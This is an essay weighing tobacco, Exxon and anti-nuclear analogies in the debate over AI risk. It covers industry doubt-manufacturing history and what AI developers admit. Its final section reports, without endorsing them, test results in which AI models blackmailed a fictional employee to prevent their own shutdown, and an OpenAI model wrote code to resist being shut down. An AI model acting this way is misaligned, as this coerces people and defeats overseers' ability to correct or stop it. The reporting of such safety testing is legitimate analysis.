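# Tobacco and Anti-Nuclear Analogies in the Debate over AI Risk

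## What the two accusations claim

People who warn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the companies that build it to the cigarette makers and the oil company Exxon, which denied dangers they knew of. Their charge, the *doubt-merchant accusation*, is that AI companies conceal or cast doubt on dangers to delay regulation. People who oppose restrictions on AI often compare these warnings to the campaigns against nuclear power. Their charge, the *anti-nuclear accusation*, is that the people who warn about AI exaggerate its dangers and so block a beneficial technology.

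The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that nobody should count on people who profit from AI to support limits on it. He compares them to tobacco representatives, who assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies, which dismissed concern about the climate "despite knowing better". In *American Nuclear Runs Through Anti-Nuke, Anti-AI Roadblocks* (2026), the columnist Duggan Flanakin likens "today's hue and cry against AI and data centers" to the campaigns that he says halted American nuclear power four decades ago. John Shanahan's newsletter republished the column.

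### Who accuses whom

*AI developers* are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the few other companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their leaders often speak very differently from cigarette executives. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and he has made a version of the doubt-merchant accusation himself. According to Minval Politika's *Глава Anthropic* ("The head of Anthropic"), he said that the industry had deceived people for too long by hiding that its technology has risks.

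*Safety advocates* argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that governments should restrict or slow it. Many fear an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hundreds of people marched through London with the group Pause AI UK in November 2026, and one marcher told a reporter that he wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems until people can do it safely (Yeni Şafak, *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*).

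*Opponents of restriction* think such measures would do more harm than good. They include Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the AI developers, and the investor Marc Andreessen. In an interview with Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang urged policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge. Andreessen (2026) has compared the fight over data centres to the fate of nuclear plants.

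Critics of present-day AI harms distrust both the developers and the safety advocates. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, reverses the tobacco comparison. He argues that cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives promote speculative future catastrophes to distract lawmakers from discrimination and deepfakes. Decca Muldowney (2026), in *AI apocalypse now?*, raises the possibility that companies hype the danger before releasing their own cybersecurity products. Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, suspects that AI companies want an official finding of existential danger because it would exempt them from antitrust law and let them stop competing.

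The developers are therefore accused of both hiding danger and exaggerating it. Both accusations could be accurate if they concern different dangers, which is roughly Kayser-Bril's position. But his evidence is mostly about timing and motive. The warnings of 2023 came while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the executives who called for a moratorium that March did not observe it. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed a story worked than that they followed a secret plan. The warnings would then be useful to the companies, but the executives could still believe them.

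The camps overlap in practice, which matters for the anti-nuclear accusation. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an October 2026 protest, included the campaign Stop the AI Race, the climate group Sunrise Movement, a nurses' union and Food & Water Watch. Several writers have made the overlap itself the charge. James Pethokoukis, in *The axis of US decline* (2026), complains that "the same activists" now oppose AI, data centres and nuclear power at once. Michael Shellenberger, in *Left's war on cheap energy and data*, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders helped shut down a Vermont reactor and now seeks a national moratorium on building data centres. Even where this is accurate, it doesn't show that the opponents are wrong about AI, since they could be wrong only about reactors. Rebutting a neighbour's objection to a data centre's water use also doesn't answer a safety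 advocate's concern about extinction.

### From precedent to conclusion

An accusation by analogy starts from a *precedent*, here tobacco, Exxon or nuclear power. The accuser lists features that the precedent shares with AI, then applies a conclusion about the precedent to AI. This inference is only as strong as the connection between the shared features and the conclusion. Cigarette makers earned money from their product, employed scientists and fought regulation, and AI developers do the same. But cigarettes are lethal because of their smoke, so these similarities between the companies don't show that language models are dangerous.

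People draw three different conclusions from these analogies, often in a single sentence: that somebody is deceiving the public, that the threat is or isn't real, and that a given restriction is right or wrong. Arguments made in 2026 show that one of these can easily be true without the others.

*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Naveen Athrappully, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that the consumer group Public Citizen and three other plaintiffs filed on 12 November 2026. They asked a California court to bar Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX Super Intelligence from developing anything more capable than their best current models. Citing the companies' own statements, the plaintiffs argue that the firms *admit* "catastrophic risks to the public" and keep building anyway. They do not allege a tobacco-style cover-up of those risks, so their case for a ban depends on the danger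 being real but not on the companies having hidden it.

The writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, reaches a policy conclusion without either. He thinks superintelligence is a fantasy that the companies sincerely believe in, but he still wants intervention because he thinks their commitment to it makes them unable to reform themselves.

*The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in Truthdig, gives a more everyday example. If a neighbour called Tom announces that his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in the apartment complex, it makes sense to call 911 even if you suspect he is lying. The example works well for a minor response, such as sending someone to look. It gives weaker support for a drastic one, since few people would demolish the building on Tom's word.

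Determining whether the danger is real requires examining the danger itself, not anyone's motives. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, an essay in Homeland Security News Wire, describes how physicists did this in 1942, when they worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that they could not.

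No such calculation exists for frontier AI, so the three conclusions are never completely independent. As the same essay concedes, most people cannot test the models and have to trust the people who build them. If those people have lied, their assurances are weaker evidence. An outsider should then be less confident that the models are safe, but still would not know that they are dangerous.

### The premises

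The doubt-merchant accusation, in full, needs four things to be true:

1. AI developers know of a serious danger in what they build.
2. They deny the danger or obscure it.
3. Their denials delay rules that would otherwise have come.
4. The delay does harm.

The word "know" makes the opening premise hard to establish. Yampolskiy, who coined the label "AI risk denier", calls people outright deniers only if they dismiss the risks of systems that already exist. He prefers to speak of skepticism about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can run safety tests on a machine that does not exist yet.

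The next premise requires intent. *Manufactured doubt* is a deliberate effort to make a finding look less certain than those making the effort know it to be. *Honest dissent* is disagreement about a danger by someone who believes what they say, whoever pays them. Yampolskiy draws a similar line between politicized and intellectual skepticism but doesn't keep to it. He cites oil companies that knew better, then explains the AI industry with Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The man Sinclair describes has failed to understand rather than lied, so an industry full of such people would be biased but would not be doing what the tobacco industry did. Olivia Guest's *We've been here before!* (2026) makes the stronger charge that AI companies are "*knowingly*" misleading the public. The charge can also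 cover more than flat denial. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023), which the physicist Max Tegmark prompted, concerns the industry's hold on academic research.

Finally, companies can delay regulation without casting doubt on the dangers. In August 2026 JB Branch, a Public Citizen official, accused the technology companies of fighting regulation "tooth and nail" and then crying for help with the dangers they had created. But the industry argument he singled out, in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, was that rules would make the United States lose its race with China. A company can argue this while conceding every danger on the list. It may be a bad argument, but making it is a different offence from casting doubt on the dangers, as the cigarette makers did.

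The anti-nuclear accusation also has four premises:

1. Safety advocates exaggerate the danger of advanced AI.
2. The fear they spread produces restrictions.
3. The restrictions block the technology.
4. What society loses by this exceeds the harm it avoids.

The charge does not require that the people warning about AI are acting in bad faith, although those who make it often say they are. Yampolskiy's paper lists many terms that skeptics had used for safety advocates by 2021, with "luddite", "technopanic" and "fearmongers" among the milder ones. A more recent essay in The American Conservative, *For Progressives, Big Tech is Becoming the New Big Oil*, also alleges partisanship, likening today's AI warnings to the case progressives made against oil in the mid-2000s. That comparison can discredit the AI warnings only for readers who already think the case against oil was unsound. The doubt-merchant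 accusation also uses oil as a precedent, but assumes the case against it was sound.

Protest and fear do not always lead to restrictions that block a technology. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* compares opponents of data centres to the Clamshell Alliance, which fought the Seabrook nuclear plant in New England. The Alliance lost, and Seabrook now supplies nearly 8% of the region's electricity. Shellenberger gives a more relevant figure, an estimate that 30 to 50% of the data-centre capacity expected today may not arrive on schedule. That capacity may still be built later, however, and delaying a data centre restricts AI models only indirectly.

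The premise about losses is the hardest to support because it compares the actual world with one that nobody has seen. Pethokoukis asks what America would look like if it had carried out a 1960s plan to build a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. He answers with a timeline of benefits from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he had asked for an optimistic alternative history. The timeline is a fair illustration of what supporters hope for, but it isn't usable as an estimate. The last two premises of the doubt-merchant accusation are hard to support for the same reason. Both accusations depend on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened without one factor (the denials or the public fear).

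### False alarms, missed alarms and honesty

Those who make the doubt-merchant accusation predict a *missed alarm*, a real danger that no one acts on in time. Those who make the anti-nuclear accusation predict a *false alarm*, a warning that people act on although the danger is absent or small. An unfounded warning that everybody ignores does not count as a false alarm here, since it does little harm.

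Examples of either mistake are easy to collect. Guest refers readers to *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 report in which the European Environment Agency gathered cases where misusing or neglecting precaution did harm. But neither a collection of ignored warnings that came true nor a collection of groundless panics shows how often warnings are right. Roughly, a restriction is justified if the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size and by the share of it that the restriction would prevent, exceeds the losses the restriction would cause. The essay on nuclear and AI claims cautions that when the possible harm is extinction, almost any loss from a restriction looks tolerable. The argument then depends on how probable extinction is, and the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

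Whether the danger is real and whether a speaker is honest are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible. The speaker in the table may be a company or a campaigner, either warning of the danger or playing it down. One entry comes from Mint's *AI doomsaying*, a September 2026 opinion piece whose writer suspects that AI executives advertise the destructive power of their products to attract investors before their companies go public.

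| | The speaker believes what they say | The speaker does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Those who warn are right; those who play it down are mistaken, and their dissent is honest | Those who play it down are manufacturing doubt (the doubt-merchant accusation) |
| The danger is absent or small | Those who warn are sincere and wrong, which is Newport's view of the AI companies | Those who warn are promoting something, which is Mint's suspicion |

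The anti-nuclear accusation can apply anywhere in the bottom row, because a campaigner can exaggerate in good faith. It requires only that the danger be smaller than advocates claim, not that it be negligible. Both accusations can therefore be true. For example, frontier models might carry a modest but real chance of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack. Developers might play this down and delay sensible rules for years, doing some harm, while advocates announce near-certain extinction and eventually win a ban that does far more harm than it prevents. Both accusations could also be false, if developers described the danger candidly and advocates had its size about right, so refuting one does not establish the other.

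### Two other uses of the same precedents

Tobacco also comes up in lawsuits that treat chatbots as harmful consumer products. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) covers Florida's suit against OpenAI and a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI. Such cases concern injuries to particular users of products already on sale, and a court can hear evidence about those injuries without taking a view on catastrophic AI risk.

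The other use concerns nuclear weapons. Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looks for lessons in the nuclear freeze movement, which campaigned against the arms race in the late 1970s and 1980s. Noah Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, attacks AI campaigners for taking that movement as their model. According to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group, has drafted an international AI agreement along the lines of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. This use of the analogy is about how rival states can restrain each other, and has little to do with whether public fear stopped the building of power stations.

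## What the tobacco companies and Exxon did

The doubt-merchant accusation assumes that the tobacco companies and Exxon knew of a danger and misled the public about it. They did, and most of the evidence comes from their own documents, so there is no need to infer bad faith from the profit motive. The two cases are often mentioned together, but they differ in how the companies used research. The tobacco companies funded research to keep a controversy going, whereas Exxon funded good research and then contradicted it in public.

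### The cigarette makers

Scientists outside the industry discovered the danger of smoking and published their findings. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey described an association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) confirmed it in 1950. The popular press then reported it.

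On 14 December 1953 the heads of every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, they agreed that they faced a crisis and decided to fight the evidence through public relations, which had worked for them before. They then hired John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

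The first result was an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, which the companies placed in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954, reaching an estimated 43 million people. The companies wrote that recent experiments on mice were "not regarded as conclusive", that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research, and that eminent doctors had publicly questioned what the experiments meant. Each claim, taken alone, was defensible at the time. Some eminent doctors did have doubts, and a tumour on a mouse does not prove much about people. The advertisement is damning mainly because of the plan behind it and what the companies did next.

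They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Its official purpose was to find out whether smoking was harmful, but *Activity of the Tobacco Industry* describes a strategy of funding science in a way that amplified sceptics and created controversy among researchers. Much of the money went to respectable university scientists who studied the general biology of cancer. Their work could be sound and still serve the companies, since each new finding about heredity or viruses let them say that cancer has many causes and that the question needed more study.

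*The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* cites the historian Karen Miller's judgement that the committee and its public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, were effectively one organization. Hill & Knowlton put out a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", and helped authors produce books with titles like *Smoke Without Fear*. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an article in JAMA, uses internal papers to examine how industry lawyers helped select which research projects to fund. Lawyers defending a company against lawsuits have reason to prefer research that is likely to help its case.

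Meanwhile, the companies' own researchers were learning what smoke contained. Helmut Wakeham, who led research at Philip Morris, reported to the company's research committee on 15 November 1961 that his staff had confirmed at least trace amounts of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. According to the historian Richard Kluger, in *The writings of Richard Kluger*, Wakeham also acknowledged that the company could and should modify its product in response. The memo shows that senior people at Philip Morris were discussing how smoke promotes tumours while the industry publicly maintained that nobody had shown that it did. It falls short of a confession, because finding traces of carcinogens does not establish that cigarettes kill.

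Official consensus soon followed. The Royal College of Physicians in London published a report on smoking in 1962, and on 11 January 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, published another after reviewing more than 7,000 articles and papers. *Inhaling Democracy*, a study of cigarette advertising in West Germany, treats these two reports as the point when the risks were generally established internationally. A company director who called the matter unsettled before the reports might have meant it, but one who did so after 1964 was contradicting the official view as well as the company's chemists.

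The most famous document dates from 1969. Someone at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, proposed using cigarette advertisements to answer the "anti-cigarette forces" and wrote that "Doubt is our product", since it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the writer's identity is an educated guess. The writer also hoped that once the company had established a controversy, it could "put across the real facts about smoking and health", which suggests the writer thought the facts were on the industry's side, or at least wrote that way to colleagues.

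A less famous memo is better evidence because its author was describing what the industry had done for years, not proposing a campaign. On 1 May 1972, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute, wrote to the institute's president that the industry had followed a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. It consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to later court findings quoted by SourceWatch. A search for flat denials alone will therefore miss much of what the companies did.

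### Judge Kessler's findings

In September 1999 the United States sued the major cigarette manufacturers and two industry organizations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote to combat organized crime. The non-jury trial began in September 2004, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 in a 1,682-page opinion.

Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years. They had suppressed research, destroyed documents, manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted and distorted the truth about low-tar cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. *U.S. District Judge Gladys Kessler's Final Opinion*, a set of extracts compiled by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, includes her findings that the companies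 had long known how smoking harmed health, had issued false denials from 1964 on and still had not admitted the truth in 2005.

The companies argued that their public statements were good-faith expressions of opinion, which would make them honest dissent rather than manufactured doubt. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its filings that this was false of their statements both on whether smoking causes disease and on whether it is addictive. Kessler therefore had to decide what the companies had believed as well as whether they had been wrong, which she could do because she had their memos.

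She rejected one of the government's charges, that the companies had intentionally kept safer cigarettes off the market, for lack of proof. She also said that she "unfortunately" could not order the multibillion-dollar remedies the government wanted, because an appeals court had ruled them out during the trial. In 2009 the appeals court upheld her main findings of liability, except those against the two industry organizations, which had by then disbanded (Tobacco Control Laws, a legal database, summarizes the ruling). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

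### Exxon's research and Exxon's statements

Exxon began research on carbon dioxide and climate in the late 1970s. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, showed the company's management committee a graph of projected warming from fossil fuels, which would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 1982 the company's research arm sent Exxon managers a briefing on the greenhouse effect, marked as proprietary and for company use only.

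*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, published in *Science* in 2023, is the most careful assessment of the quality of this research. They examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

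Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. They counted it as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. By this measure, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some documents gave high, low and central versions of the same forecast, and counting each set once gives 10 out of 12 (83%). Adjusting for actual carbon dioxide emissions gives 75% by either count. On average, Exxon's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03 °C for academic and government models from the same era.

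This way of counting favors forecasts with wide error bars, and two of the projections that failed had no error bars at all. So Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a model's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and anything below zero is worse than predicting no change. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models 72%. The independent models averaged 69%. The earliest projection, from 1977, was poor and predicted too much warming, but the overall result is the same on both measures.

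The company's representatives spoke very differently in public. A 1988 internal memo set out the aim to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2005 he told a television interviewer that the science could not determine whether people were causing the warming, and mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference in warming would be 1.3 °C.

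Exxon's scientists reported an uncertainty of about 21% either way in their warming projections, compared with 16% for independent academics. But that range ruled out the idea that people were not warming the planet, which the company's executives still treated as possible.

ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone and says that its critics have drawn the wrong conclusions. Its most substantial objection came in 2020, in reply to an earlier paper by Supran and Oreskes. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999, and ExxonMobil complained that the paper had lumped them together, so that one firm's research appeared to contradict the other's advertisements. The objection was fair to raise, but it applies much less to the 2023 paper, which used projections only from Exxon and the merged company. The 1988 memo was Exxon's, and the remarks by Raymond and Tillerson discussed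 above were made after the merger. Company scientists were still publishing projections in 2003, so the executives cannot claim that the research was long past by then.

In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that it had been falsely accused. He is probably right about the science, but the results don't show what any particular executive had read or believed, which is the kind of question Kessler settled by trial. Two of the three authors have also provided expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work. Readers troubled by this can check the projections themselves, because the documents are in public archives, including ExxonMobil's own.

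Exxon's knowledge of global warming was mostly not secret, though the slogan "Exxon knew" suggests it was. Five of the twelve documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, and Supran and colleagues conclude that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists did. An official in 1985 could have asked any of those scientists about global warming. Exxon's offence was telling the public that such science could not be trusted, even though its own internal science was largely sound.

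### Four tests

These histories suggest four things to look for in any industry:

1. *Internal knowledge*: people inside the company had concluded that the danger was real, or had strong evidence that it was.
2. *Contradictory public statements*: the company told the public something that its own people had reason to think false or misleading.
3. *Research paid for to sustain a controversy*: the company funded studies for their usefulness in argument, whatever they found.
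4. *Measurable delay*: rules came later than they would have otherwise, by an amount that somebody can estimate.

A company manufactures doubt when its public statements contradict what it knows internally. It can do this by paying for research, but it doesn't have to. To call the company a doubt merchant, a critic must also show that the doubt caused delay, though the delay is not evidence of whether the company was honest.

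| Test | Tobacco companies | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge | Met: memos from 1961 or earlier, and a court's findings | Met: projections as good as those of independent scientists |
| Contradictory public statements | Met: a court found decades of false denials | Met: repeated statements by chief executives up to 2015 |
| Research paid for to sustain a controversy | Met: the research committee and its lawyers | Weakly met: its own research was sound, though it funded a think tank that disputed the science |
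| Measurable delay | Intended and likely, but of unknown length | Likely, but Supran and colleagues assert it without measuring it |

The think tank, the Cato Institute, published a report in 2004 claiming that believers in global cooling had once had "the upper hand" among scientists, but only about 14% of the relevant papers from 1965 to 1977 anticipated cooling. The claim misrepresents history, but making it is very different from running a research programme that lawyers help to steer. The comparison between technology companies' university grants and tobacco money therefore depends on what the cigarette makers did, and Exxon's conduct adds little support to it.

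Delay is the weak point in both cases. Panzer's phrase "holding strategy" is good evidence that the tobacco industry wanted to buy time. *Harmful Marketing* describes one attempt in detail. In states considering limits on marketing to young people, the industry launched a campaign that supposedly helped parents stop their children from smoking. The industry never meant the campaign to reach parents and used it to reassure politicians that regulation was unnecessary.

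But the companies' desire for delay doesn't prove that they caused it. Congress passed a law on cigarette labels in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report, so most of any delay that doubt caused to this first step must have come before 1964. Measuring that delay would require knowing how quickly doctors and officials would have agreed without the research committee, which nobody can learn from the documents. Smokers liked smoking, and governments had other reasons to go easy on the industry. *Inhaling Democracy* recounts how tobacco firms in post-war West Germany lobbied for their trade as an important part of economic policy, an argument that didn't require disputing the link to cancer.

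The most clearly dated delay in the tobacco story came from ordinary litigation rather than from spreading doubt. In 2006, Kessler ordered the companies to publish "corrective statements" about smoking. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the advertisements ran only in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals, and signs did not go up in shops until October 2023.

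### A paid sceptic who meant it

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher is hard to classify under any definition of manufactured doubt. He helped invent modern experimental design, and he spent his last years disputing that cigarettes cause lung cancer. He was also a consultant to the tobacco industry.

Fisher (1959) collected his letters and lectures in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*. He accepted that smokers got more lung cancer, but argued that the correlation allowed other explanations. Early cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In support of the inherited explanation, he cited German data on twins, in which 24% of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, against 51% of non-identical pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other,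 so Fisher obtained British data that included pairs separated at or soon after birth. Of 27 separated identical pairs, only 4 differed in whether they smoked.

He also cited early figures suggesting that lung cancer patients inhaled less often than other smokers. Anyone who believed the statistics, he said, should also believe that inhaling protects the lungs. He pointed out, too, that lung cancer was rising faster in men even though women had taken up smoking in large numbers.

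Fisher's arguments were clever but wrong. A cancer that takes decades to develop should rise first in men, who took up cigarettes first. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that the theory about heredity fails on arithmetic. Suppose that smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and that a gene accounts for the whole difference. Even if only carriers of the gene ever got the disease, carriers would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If some non-carriers got it too, the imbalance would have to be greater still. Fisher's twin data showed that heredity has some influence on smoking, but didn't reveal a gene that also causes lung cancer, let alone one distributed so unevenly.

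Still, he seems to have believed all of it. He conceded there was a good case for further investigation. When a critic objected that his genetic theory could not explain why lung cancer was becoming more common, he agreed, but said he had never expected it to. He proposed a kind of study that could have gone against him, and he staked his reputation on the outcome, predicting that statistics would suffer for a "catastrophic and complacent howler". Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, judged his analysis flawed by an unwillingness to look at all the data, and thought his consulting work and his own smoking might have influenced him. That charge of bias is plausible, but he could have been biased in this way and still sincere.

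Fisher counts as an honest dissenter under the four tests. Nobody has produced a private letter in which he admits that cigarettes kill, so he doesn't meet the tests of internal knowledge and contradictory statements. But the companies that benefited from his dissent could truthfully tell the public that one of the world's greatest statisticians was unconvinced, while their own chemists were identifying carcinogens. Companies can manufacture doubt almost entirely from honest dissent, so evidence that a company funds a sceptic doesn't show whether he is lying, and the company may be deceiving the public even if he is sincere.

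*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes something similar and gave this style of accusation its name. It follows a small group of American physicists who disputed findings on acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had overseen a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. The book makes a strong case that the same people and methods moved from tobacco to the environment. But it attributes their actions mainly to politics, arguing that these men, who had built their careers in the Cold War, saw regulation as a threat to freedom. If that is right, some of them may have believed what they were saying.

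*How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), a statistics blog post discussing Fisher and this literature, describes a separate harm. The industry promoted junk science and also did its best to lower the credibility of scientific thinking in general. A public that has learned to distrust all experts is harder to warn about the next danger, whether or not any company lies about it.

### How the papers came out

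Outsiders waited about forty years for good evidence of what the tobacco companies had known. In May 1994 a source calling himself "Mr. Butts", later identified as Merrell Williams, sent some 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of JAMA articles on these papers, also drew on documents from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco. It described the collection as the first look at the industry's inner workings during a crucial period. Lawsuits by American states then forced the companies to release many more documents, which became the core of the federal case.

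Getting evidence from the tobacco companies was slow even for a court. *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the U.S. Department of Justice's history of the case, records that Kessler's court asked Australia in October 2002 for the testimony of Nicholas Cannar, a former head of legal affairs at British American Tobacco. He and the company fought the request in Australia, and American lawyers questioned him only in June 2004, in private. The next month, Kessler's court found that eleven Philip Morris executives "at the highest corporate level" had violated its order to preserve documents. It barred them from testifying and fined Philip Morris $2.75 million.

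Exxon's internal documents took almost as long to become public. Black briefed the management committee in 1977, and investigative journalists published the documents in 2015, 38 years later. Across the two cases, the evidence came from a leak, lawsuits with the power to compel disclosure, Congress and reporters, rather than from routine inspections by regulators.

The evidence of danger was public much earlier. The Surgeon General's committee reached its conclusion thirty years before Glantz opened his parcel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on global temperature, twenty years before the Exxon story broke. Both bodies relied on published research and did not need admissions from the companies.

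## Whether AI developers hide dangers they know of

In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI developers signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. In January 1954, by contrast, the cigarette makers told newspaper readers that the experiments linking smoking to cancer were inconclusive. Anyone who compares AI developers to cigarette makers has to address this difference first.

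### What the developers admit

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning, urges the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with several senior scientists at their companies. More than 350 people signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The organizers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also mentions executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta".

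Signing committed the signatories to little, though, since the sentence names no company and proposes no law. On the day the statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy.

The developers have also published unflattering findings about their own products, which is harder to dismiss. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an employee named Kyle was about to shut the system down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to send evidence of the affair to the firm's board unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown within five minutes. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that almost all the popular models Anthropic tested from other companies also resorted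 to blackmail, and that Claude no longer did so after Anthropic made changes.

Amodei then cited this result in an opinion piece that opposed a ten-year ban on AI regulation, against his own industry's interests. In the piece, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies Off the Hook*, he compared the experiment to testing an aeroplane in a wind tunnel. He added that an OpenAI model had sometimes written code to stop itself from being shut down, and that Google had said one of its models was approaching the point where it could help people carry out cyberattacks.

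Philip Morris did not publish its equivalent finding, Helmut Wakeham's 1961 report on carcinogens in smoke. AI developers still decide which tests to run and which results to publish, so their reports can mislead by omission. But a company following the tobacco strategy would probably not have published the blackmail experiment.

In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme "60 Minutes", Amodei himself warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. He gave this as a reason for speaking openly. Asked about the criticism that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater", he replied that people could verify some of its claims now and that others would depend on the future. CBS News noted that Congress had not yet passed any law requiring commercial developers to test for safety, so the companies were largely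 policing themselves.

His language has since become stronger. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilization-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also complained, according to Minval Politika, that many companies had tried to present AI as purely positive.

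The word "lied" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement, which he and his two main rivals all signed. He may have meant other companies, or the more optimistic tone of everyday advertising. To support a charge of lying, a critic would need to identify a company, a specific danger, and a public assurance that people inside the company knew was false.

### Admitting the danger and carrying on

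In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander made a version of the Exxon comparison that allows for AI developers' openness about the risks. In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he imagines ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change. The company has consulted leading environmentalists and firmly promises to do everything they want once climate change "starts to be a real threat", but it will keep selling oil until then. Alexander thought OpenAI had just published the same kind of statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human ability.

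He wonders whether OpenAI might be lying, but his main complaint is that it puts off acting. Exxon's real executives disputed the science, whereas the ones he imagines accept it but delay acting. A company that behaves like this may be reckless, but it isn't deceiving anyone about the danger, so the second premise of the doubt-merchant accusation is false of it.

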